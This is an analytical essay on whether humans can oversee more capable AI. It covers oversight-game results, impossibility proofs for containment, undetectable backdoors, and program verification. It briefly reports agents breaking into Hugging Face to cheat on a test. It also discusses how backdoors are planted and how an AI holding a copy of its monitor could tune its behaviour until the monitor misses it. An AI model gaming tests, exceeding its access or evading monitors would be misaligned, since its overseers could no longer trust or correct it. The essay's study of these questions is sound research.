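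As their measure of general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. These are Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If the opponent's rating exceeds the overseer's by d points, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A model rated 400 points below another should therefore win about 1 comparison in 11. But a model's general ability may not match its skill at a particular game. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in every game, then fitted lines showing how these ratings rose with general ability. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability.

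| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two stronger models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

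All four estimates allow the overseer help from models of intermediate ability. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Nesting can improve that chance only when the game already favors the overseer. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and that an overseer and an opponent of equal ability are evenly matched. A single step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or about 6% together. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps about 58%.

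The fitted lines also suggest that some kinds of oversight get harder faster than others. In Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped the overseer but hardly helped the opponent. In Backdoor Code, it helped the opponent more than the overseer, mostly because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, though they were no better at hiding them.

These results are discouraging, but they don't establish a general rule. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what people like rather than how capable a model is. The overseers in these games also lacked the activation probes and network records that OpenAI's monitors now use.

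### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the clearest case of people trusting work they could not have produced. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. No group of people could have followed that many agents as they worked, but nobody needed to, because the proof is in a form a computer can check.

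The premise that judging work takes ability comparable to producing it is false for formal proofs. A proof checker such as Lean requires every step of a proof to be written in a formal language, and a small program compares each step with a fixed set of rules. One rule allows a proof that contains "if A, then B" and "A" to add "B", whatever A and B mean and whatever the reason for combining them. The program could never have found the Navier–Stokes proof, but it can reject a faulty one however clever the system that wrote it.

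People can also check a proof without understanding the system that found it. According to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and the proof has passed several important computer checks. In a warning published two days after the announcement, Wang described the AI involved as an "alien mind" that people don't understand.

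The checker confirms only that a proof establishes its stated theorem, so a person still has to check that the theorem is the right one. OpenAI's September proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof for a fluid with no outside force. A computer can check either proof, but only a person who reads the statements carefully will know which problem each one solves. Small conventions can also make a formula mean something its writer didn't intend. For example, when Lean subtracts 5 from 3 using natural numbers, the result is 0.

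A valid proof also doesn't show what else a system did while producing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and a correct final answer would not have revealed that.

Most of the work that people want to supervise has no such checker. Elasky and colleagues give creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as examples of fields where training still depends heavily on ratings by human experts or AI. Their results come from code and logic puzzles, and they don't know whether debate would help as much elsewhere. The most important questions about an AI system may be the hardest to put into a formal language. *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training AI assistants to answer questions such as whether another model has an objective it would not disclose. A small program cannot confirm an answer of "no", so people have to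 decide how far to trust the assistant.

### Which version of the claim survives

If the claim is that nobody can ever judge work they couldn't have produced, the Navier–Stokes proof is enough to refute it, and the judge that could solve only one puzzle in eight is further evidence against it.

A narrower claim, that no known method lets people reliably supervise much more capable systems on open-ended work, has held so far. Debate makes human judges more accurate, but they still choose the wrong one of two options about 42% of the time. In three of the four oversight games, the overseer loses at least 86% of the time at a 400-point capability gap.

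Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts go further, because they concern systems that surpass people at almost everything. These forecasts have also held so far, but they have hardly been tested, because nobody has built such a system. Wang's statement is too vague to score, since nobody has defined what it would mean for a system to be 1,000 times smarter than a person.

Researchers can test the narrower claim before superintelligence exists by giving non-experts an AI assistant and asking them to judge work in a field where experts know the right answers. This approach is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of the two groups. A convincing test would use open-ended tasks, include AI systems that try to mislead the judges, and set an acceptable error rate beforehand. If non-experts repeatedly stayed within that rate as the systems became more capable, that would be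 strong evidence against the claim.

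## Mathematical proofs that oversight is impossible

Most claims that AI oversight is infeasible depend on evidence, so better tools could overturn them, but a few come with mathematical proofs. The best-known proof concerns a program that would check whether other programs are harmful. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 theorem about whether programs stop.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

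A program halts if it eventually stops. One that prints "hello" halts, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. Other programs are much harder to judge. A program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture halts only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who could always tell whether programs halt could settle such conjectures without looking for a proof.

Turing showed that no program can always tell. Suppose someone has written one, called H, which takes any program and any input and always gives the right answer, "halts" or "runs forever". A mischievous programmer could use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of a program and follows these steps:

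1. Use H to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input.
2. If H's answer is "halts", run forever.
3. If H's answer is "runs forever", stop.

When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is "halts" and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. The proof does not depend on how H works, so it also applies to programs far more capable than today's, including AI systems.

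In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to behaviour in general. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "cat". To find out whether a program T halts, we could write a new program that runs T, hides anything T prints, and then prints "cat". The new program prints "cat" exactly when T halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem covers every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not properties of a program's structure. As *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out, a checker can count how many states a program's description contains, but safety depends on what the program does.

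### The proof about harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the same construction to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagined a function, Harm(R, D), that always correctly decides whether running program R on input D will harm people. They then described a program, HaltHarm, that runs any chosen program T on an input I, in isolation from the world, and afterwards does something harmful. HaltHarm causes harm only if T halts. A perfect harm-checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker exists.

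That much is a theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so that predicting its behaviour would involve predicting the behaviour of every program. They conclude that "total containment" is impossible. By their definition, containing a machine means stopping it when there is reason to predict harm and letting it run otherwise. Never switching the machine on would prevent all harm but would not meet this definition.

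Other descriptions of the result went further than the proof. The Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked, titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which covers every kind of control. In an early draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), the researchers themselves wrote that containment was impossible, without the word "total". In the published version, they also added a paragraph accepting that approximate checkers are possible and that their error rate could be arbitrarily small, though never zero.

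### What the theorem leaves open

A month later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved that far more complicated software works as specified. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

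CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this, and argue that such a restricted system would be of little use for problems such as epidemics and climate change. The growth of AI agents supports their argument, since writing and running new code is now a large part of what agents do. But an operator could let an agent write any program and still require each one to pass a check before it runs.

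The theorem also doesn't rule out checks with a time limit. A checker can find out whether a program will do something in its next million steps by running a sealed copy for that many steps. This works well for harm that happens inside a computer, but less well for harm that depends on how people respond.

Real computers also have limited memory, so a program running without outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such machines, since a checker could in principle run the program until one of these happens. But even 300 bits of memory have about 10^90 possible states, so the check could take far longer than the age of the universe.

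The most useful exception is a checker that may answer "unknown". Suppose an AI agent writes small programs to pay a company's bills, and no program may pay out more than £100. The checker reads each program without running it and adds up the payments. If the program could take either of two branches, the checker counts the more expensive one. It approves the program if the total is £100 or less, and otherwise answers "unknown", which the company treats as a rejection.

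| Program | Most it can really pay | Checker's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £40, then £30 if the supplier is local or £50 if not | £90 | £90 | Approved |
| Pay £70, then £40 | £110 | £110 | Rejected |
| Pay £80 if the order is large or £20 if not, then £10 if the order is large or £60 if not | £90 | £140 | Rejected |
| Run T, which makes no payments, then pay £500 | £500 if T halts, £0 if not | £500 | Rejected |

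This checker never approves a bad program, because no step can pay more than the amount the checker counts for it. It does reject some good ones. The third program never pays more than £90, but the checker rejects it because it doesn't account for the fact that an order can't be both large and small. The agent could fix this by rewriting the program with a single branch, which pays £80 and £10 for a large order and £20 and £60 for a small one. The checker would then calculate a maximum of £90 and approve the program.

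The last program has the same form as HaltHarm. The checker rejects it without finding out whether T halts. If T never halts, the rejection is a mistake, but nobody loses money. Any checker that always reaches a verdict must be wrong about some programs, but its designer can make sure that all its mistakes are false alarms.

The company could also avoid the need for prediction by having its bank refuse any payment that would take a program's total above £100. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the theorem as a limit on monitoring AI systems while they run. The theorem does limit monitors that must foresee every later effect of an action, but the bank only has to recognise a forbidden payment when it arrives.

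Both methods work because "more than £100" is easy to define, but nobody has an equally precise definition of sabotage or manipulation. A checker that rejected everything that might be manipulative would reject most emails. For most harms that worry people, the lack of a precise definition is a bigger obstacle than the halting problem.

### Yampolskiy's broader case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable for many other reasons. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he considers what a self-driving car might do when a passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait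 for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them. He argues that none of these guarantees both safety and human control.

His proof against explicit control uses a paradoxical order. An AI told to "Disobey!" can't consistently obey or disobey, because each would amount to the other. The logic is sound, and it shows that no machine can follow every possible order. But a self-driving car that reported this order as meaningless and followed all the others would be about as controllable as anyone could want.

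Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is a reasonable philosophical worry, but not a mathematical proof. He thinks that if an AI acted on what humanity would want after a very long period of moral growth, the people with those wishes would be so different from us that the AI would no longer be serving us.

Yampolskiy also borrows theorems from other fields. Conant and Ashby proved that, under certain conditions, the simplest of the most successful regulators of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy adds the premise that people can't model a superintelligence, and concludes that they can't control one. That premise is an extrapolation. The theorem also concerns only the best possible regulator, and a less than perfect one can still be adequate without a full model, as when a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without modeling the air currents in it.

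The largest step in the argument is from saying that control would be imperfect to saying that it would be useless. Yampolskiy's proofs are about achieving safety and control with 100% certainty. He dismisses anything less, writing that where human survival is concerned "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and it is hard to reconcile with his statement that giving up some capability in return for some control could produce a system that is very beneficial and only somewhat risky.

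In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of advanced AI will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a model that decides on mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation listing all 100 facts and their weights is useless to a person, and one that mentions only two leaves out the other 98.

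Yampolskiy supports this with a theorem about compression. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,023 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten every ten-digit string without losing information. The same is true for any length, and fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 digits or more. He infers that some AI decisions cannot be shortened into explanations either.

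The theorem is correct, but the inference depends on the decisions resembling random strings. Ordinary text compresses well because it has patterns, and a trained network has patterns too. An explanation also doesn't need enough information to rebuild the model. If the mortgage model refuses everyone with no income, regardless of the other 99 facts, then "you have no income" is a short and completely accurate explanation of one such refusal. Other refusals may have no short, accurate explanation, but finding out how many requires research on actual models.

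### Cohen's proof about viruses

Computer security has had a similar theorem for about forty years. In 1984 Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study computer viruses, showed that perfect virus detection is undecidable. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, then spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus. The detector would be wrong in both cases, so it could not be perfect.

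Nobody has found a flaw in the proof, but antivirus software is still useful. It compares files with records of known viruses and looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a program that alters many others. It misses some new viruses and sometimes blocks harmless files, but most users are better off with it than without it. In a practical version of Cohen's contradictory program, virus writers can run popular antivirus products on their own computers and revise a virus until the products miss it. An AI system with a copy of its monitor could do the same, so developers have good reason not to give it one.

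Antivirus companies can tolerate some misses because their customers can usually recover. When a new virus gets through, its victims restore their files, the companies study it, and everyone else gets an update. If an AI system's first undetected act is a catastrophe, nobody can do any of this. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people open phone apps all day, though nobody has proved that doing so won't start a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. One reason to share their doubt is that a superintelligence might look for gaps in its users' defences, which ordinary apps don't do.

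Whether imperfect checking is good enough therefore depends on its error rate. If a monitor misses one harmful attempt in a billion, and a system makes a million independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%. The theorem allows that error rate and any lower one above zero, but it gives no reason to think engineers can achieve it, especially against a system that learns from its failures. For a few extremely dangerous actions, operators could also use a checker like the one for payments and accept many false alarms, if they can specify those actions exactly.

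### Hard in the worst case

Many questions about neural networks are decidable but may take too many steps to answer. Großmann lists several recent proofs of this kind. For example, checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it. Großmann concludes that a general method of certifying alignment is unlikely, but notes that the results describe the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to check.

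*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves similar results about finding circuits. It covers multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of every transformer. One of the problems it studies is finding a small set of neurons that can reproduce, on its own, the network's answer to an input. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 10^301 possible sets. If the standard belief about such problems is correct, no method can reliably avoid an enormous search. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallower or the set can be slightly larger than the smallest one.

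Researchers can easily solve a more modest problem, finding a circuit that gives the network's answer and contains at least one essential neuron. They remove neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back, which takes at most 1,000 tests. The circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful, and it may fail on other inputs, but it could still help to explain a decision.

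Worst-case proofs show that some networks are hard to analyse, but not that typical ones are. Adolfi and colleagues proved that some circuit problems can be translated into a kind of logic puzzle. The general puzzle problem is NP-complete, but software often solves large instances quickly. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in a model, though its speed doesn't guarantee that it finds the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that real networks are easier than the worst case, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't behave like the full model, but they also write that their results should not stop people from trying.

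### Backdoors that nobody can find

The difference between worst-case and typical difficulty matters less if an opponent can choose the case. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or refuse loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor that lets any applicant get a loan by slightly changing the amount requested, in a way that only the company can calculate.

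One version uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model treats the last few digits of an application as a signature and changes its answer if the signature is valid. A tester who only submits applications would have to forge a signature to discover this. Someone who examined the model's weights might notice the part that verifies signatures, so the researchers also designed a version that withstands this examination. In that version, the company trains the model on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can distinguish the result from a model trained without tampering unless it can also solve problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve efficiently.

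This stronger proof covers only two simple kinds of network, one of which has a single hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the work to deep networks. The proofs all assume that someone plants the backdoor deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary training produces hidden behaviour of this kind. They do weaken Potts's argument that networks should be understandable because researchers can observe everything inside them, since a person can have every weight of a backdoored model and still have no practical way to find the backdoor.

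Two years later, two of the four researchers and two new colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that people can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers, keeping only the last two digits, for example, and gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add 27 and 45 safely, a user picks a random number such as 60. The program computes 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which is −15 and becomes 85 after adding 100. It then adds 87 and 85 to get 172, which it shortens to 72, the right answer. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. Each attempt relies on three answers from the program, so it goes wrong at most about 45% of the time, and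 with enough attempts the right answer will be the most common. A backdoor that responds to "27 + 45" is very unlikely to be triggered, because the program almost never receives that sum.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that related methods work when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a nearly linear relationship. They call this preliminary evidence, and nobody has shown that the answers to questions people ask language models follow such patterns. Their work is still a good example of how to respond to an impossibility proof. The proof ruled out detection, so they looked for a defence that didn't need it. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, argues that such proofs are valuable because they help researchers decide where to focus.

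### When a hardness assumption fails

Results about circuits and backdoors depend on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard. Two well-known assumptions of this type turned out to be false in October 2026. One concerned 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The standard methods take about n² and n³ steps respectively, and many researchers assumed that no method had a smaller exponent because nobody had found one in decades.

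*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents methods that solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered the underlying algorithm. This is a major result for theorists because it also speeds up many related problems, but it changes almost nothing in practice. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps, and the new method's extra work could easily outweigh that saving. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the new exponent to halve the number of steps.

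The result also shows that a valid impossibility proof can be bypassed with methods it doesn't cover. A 1970 proof showed that programs for a close relative of the shortest-paths problem need n³ operations if they use only addition and comparison. That proof is still correct, but the new method avoids the limit by turning the problem into one about counting triangles in a network, which it solves using multiplication.

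Specialists had considered one of the problems involved among the most reliably hard in their field, so the result is a reason to be less confident in other hardness assumptions, including those behind undetectable backdoors. But even if those assumptions turned out to be false, that might not help anyone find a backdoor. The assumptions are that no method can solve certain problems in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, n. A method that took n^100 steps would refute them, but it would need 10^300 steps for a problem of size 1,000.

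## Two claims about software: program verification and missile defence

Long before anyone tried to supervise AI agents, computer scientists argued over whether people could show that a large ordinary program was correct. Rice's theorem did not settle the matter, because it rules out a method that works for every program, and engineers wanted to check particular ones. Testing alone could not show correctness, because even a program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs of inputs. A computer trying a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to test them all.

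Program verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. Suppose a program adds up a list by starting a total at 0 and adding one number at a time. After k steps, the total equals the sum of the first k numbers. This is true when k is 0, and if it is true after one step, it is true after the next. It is therefore true at the end of a list of any length. Programmers call a statement that stays true in this way an invariant.

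### The case against proving programs correct

In the 1970s many researchers hoped to extend such proofs to the programs that businesses and governments use. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that this effort would fail. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by explaining it to colleagues, reworking it and using it in other proofs, which tends to expose errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found a fatal flaw that formal logic had not caught.

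De Millo and colleagues thought that a proof about a program would never go through this process because it would be long and extremely dull. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof and wrote, "Nobody is ever going to read it." People would have to accept it on faith or not at all. Some supporters of verification conceded that it was impractical for most software but thought it worth the trouble for missile systems and air-traffic control. De Millo and colleagues replied that nobody would get through the proofs, however great the benefit.

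They called fully automated verifiers "out of the question", partly because some simple mathematical statements have impossibly long formal proofs. They added that even if someone built a verifier, it would never output "VERIFIED", because every program of any size contains mistakes.

They also had objections that did not depend on readers. Someone has to turn an informal wish into a formal specification, and no proof can show that this was done well. Real specifications are also long and keep changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Changing one line of a program might mean starting the proof again.

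In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer added in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process. He argued that only experience can show whether a chip behaves as assumed in the proof. For example, users learned in 1994 that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong, which it would have done even when running a perfectly verified program.

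Supporters of verification thought their critics were attacking a position that few sensible people held. Ten computer scientists protested to the journal that had published Fetzer's article. Leslie Lamport made a similar complaint in a note on his own *Letter to the Editor*, which he had written to the same journal about the 1979 paper. He thought the paper contrasted a reasonable kind of engineering that ignored verification with an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive supporters wanted, though he admitted that there were quite a few such supporters.

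### A compiler and a kernel

A compiler translates code into instructions for a processor, and a mistake in the compiler can break a correct program. In the 2000s Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France built CompCert, a compiler for the language C, and proved that the instructions it produces do what the original program specifies. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). That was close to the estimate of De Millo and colleagues, who had said that a "sufficiently fanatical researcher" might give two or three years to such a job.

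Their prediction was wrong. Leroy's team wrote the proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof checker like Lean, so nobody had to read all 42,000 lines for the proof to be useful.

A proof can still be about the wrong thing, so a test by outsiders was valuable. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr at the University of Utah published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They generated random C programs, translated each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the answers differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong instructions for some valid program.

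CompCert's early mistakes were in parts that the proof did not cover. After its developers fixed these, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more wrong instructions. No other compiler in the study did as well. The bugs found in the other compilers show that the test could find such mistakes.

In 2009, a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein proved that the C code of an operating system kernel called seL4 meets its specification, and found more than a hundred bugs in the process. A kernel controls access to memory and hardware, so a bug in it can expose everything else on the machine. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the work required 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C.

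| Program | Lines of proof per line of program |
|---|---|
| The example De Millo and colleagues imagined | 67 |
| seL4 | 23 |
| CompCert | 8 |

The figure for CompCert, 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, comes from Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). De Millo and colleagues had overestimated the length of the proofs, but verification still took an enormous amount of work. At CompCert's rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, and nobody was going to fund that. Spiwack writes in *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026) that formal proofs stayed "at best an afterthought" among programmers for half a century.

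Fetzer's objection also still holds. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked and, at first, that the compiler did too. But his objection is about certainty, and users of seL4 wanted fewer bugs. The objection would count against verification in practice only if most failures came from things that proofs leave out.

### When AI writes the proofs

AI has reduced the work needed to verify programs. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann argued that proofs suit language models unusually well, since a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem that applied this approach to 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

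Developers already test these libraries by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into specifications, wrote proofs that the code met them, and used Rocq to check the proofs. A fuzz test might show that a million images did not crash an image decoder, while the corresponding proof shows that no image below a certain size can crash it. One bug Claude found appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of fuzzing had missed it. Claude also repaired faulty code and proved the repaired versions correct.

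*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines. The project covered 239 entry points (places where a test can feed input to a library), so even the lower figure averages about 750,000 lines per entry point. De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read such long proofs, but the proofs are useful anyway. Mathematicians, whose habits the 1979 paper presented as the model, now accept machine-checked proofs too long for anyone to read.

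The guarantee is narrower than "correct" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that it applies to inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. The proofs are about the compiled instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but they still don't cover the physical chip in Fetzer's argument. They show that a program will exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory. They don't show that its output is right, so a payroll program that paid every employee the wrong amount could pass.

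To rule that out, somebody has to write down what each employee should get. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that as proofs become cheaper, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells help with this, but one of Anthropic's experiments supports them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs containing 21 known bugs and asked it to argue informally that the code was correct. The model found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the invariant itself, and all 21 when the researchers supplied it. The experiment used no proof checker, so its result concerns the difficulty of identifying the right rule, which is the part of the job that De Millo and colleagues said formal methods could not do.

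Verified software can still fail in the parts its proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes running a verified compression program 105 million times. The tester found no memory errors in the application's own code, but found two bugs outside the part the proofs covered, one of them in the software that runs Lean programs. The 1979 paper's warning is therefore still worth heeding. It said that people would remove safeguards from a program they believed was proved, and compared this to the *Titanic*.

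CompCert and seL4 refute the claim that nobody could usefully verify a real program. The claim that automated verifiers were out of the question has also been refuted, though that took much longer. The warnings about specifications have held so far.

### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles using sensors and weapons in space and on the ground. Software would have to find the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether they had hit. Estimates of its size went as high as ten million lines of code.

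David Parnas, a leading software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, joined the programme's panel on computing in 1985 and resigned within weeks. He explained why in a set of short essays published that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software, not that nobody could write it.

Parnas argued that engineers come to trust large programs by using them, watching them fail and correcting them, and that they could not do this with a missile shield. Its designers would have to specify its behaviour without knowing what the Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, and the Soviets would be trying to surprise them. Simulations would include only the tricks that somebody had thought of. The first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would last about an hour. That would leave no time for debugging,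 and parts of the network would be under attack throughout.

He considered program verification but rejected it because he thought that nobody could produce a proof for software of that size and that there was no adequate specification to prove it against. Better tools have weakened his first reason much more than his second.

The panel that Parnas had left disagreed with him. In its December 1985 report, named after the Eastport Study Group, it said that engineers could build the software if they chose the right design. Many groups of satellites would fight more or less independently, instead of one program directing the whole battle. Each group would be simpler and easier to test, and the failure of one need not make the others fail.

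This would help with damage and random faults, but much less with a mistake in the software itself, because groups running the same program would tend to fail in the same situation. It also wouldn't reveal what the decoys will look like.

Other supporters pointed to the American telephone network, which ran on millions of lines of code and hardly ever failed. In January 1990, one of AT&T's switching computers reset itself, and the messages it sent on recovering triggered a bug in neighbouring switches, which reset in turn. The fault spread through all 114 switches, and for nine hours about half of the network's long-distance calls failed. Engineers fixed the bug the same day. The network had been reliable because they had spent decades finding and fixing problems in daily use, an opportunity the designers of a missile shield would not have had.

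People also disagreed about how good the shield had to be. Many of its defenders said an imperfect shield could still deter an attack. The Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads, so a shield that stopped 99% of them would let through 100. That is far from making nuclear weapons obsolete, but it might make a planned first strike look pointless. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but Parnas's argument is harder to answer, because without a realistic test nobody could tell whether the shield would stop 99% of the warheads or 10%. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, came close to agreeing with him in 1988, when it saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

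The United States never built the missile shield. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping a limited attack, and two years later the Clinton administration ended the programme, after the country had spent about $30 billion on it. The country later deployed interceptors designed to stop a handful of missiles from a state such as North Korea. They have hit their targets in little more than half of their tests, even though the testers knew a lot about the targets in advance. Stopping a handful of missiles is a different task from stopping a large attack, so these results don't settle whether Parnas was right about the larger task.

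Parnas's claim has held so far, but nothing has tested it. In 2025 President Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a new missile shield that would include interceptors in space. Neither completing it nor using it successfully in war would refute Parnas, since he denied only that people could know beforehand that the system would work. A better test would be to have engineers predict from simulations how well smaller defences will do on first use against an enemy trying to surprise them, and then check how often the predictions are right.

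### Why one claim fell and the other did not

The most obvious difference is size. The missile shield would have had more than a thousand times as much code as seL4, and at seL4's rate a proof would have taken about 23,000 person-years. In 1985 this was a strong argument by itself. It is weaker now that AI can write millions of lines of proof, so anyone who relied mainly on size would have to reconsider.

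The shield's larger amount of code would not have made verification impossible if people had known what the software was supposed to do. Leroy's team had a published standard that defines what a C program means, and no enemy was changing it. Klein's team could decide what the kernel should do. But Soviet engineers controlled part of the shield's specification, because they could choose the attacks it had to defeat. A proof could have shown that the software would defeat every attack on a list, but not that the list was complete.

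Compiler writers can also afford to be wrong. If CompCert mistranslates a program, somebody reports it and the next version is better, and researchers can run millions of trials without hurting anyone. Missile defence gives few chances to learn, and they can be expensive. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The system counted time in tenths of a second, and its software stored the fraction 1/10 with an error of about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for around 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so its clock was off by

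3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the Patriot searched for it in the wrong part of the sky. The designers had expected a battery to run for only a few hours at a time. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, in time to protect against later missiles. A correction delivered after a full nuclear attack would have been useless, because there would have been no later missiles to intercept.

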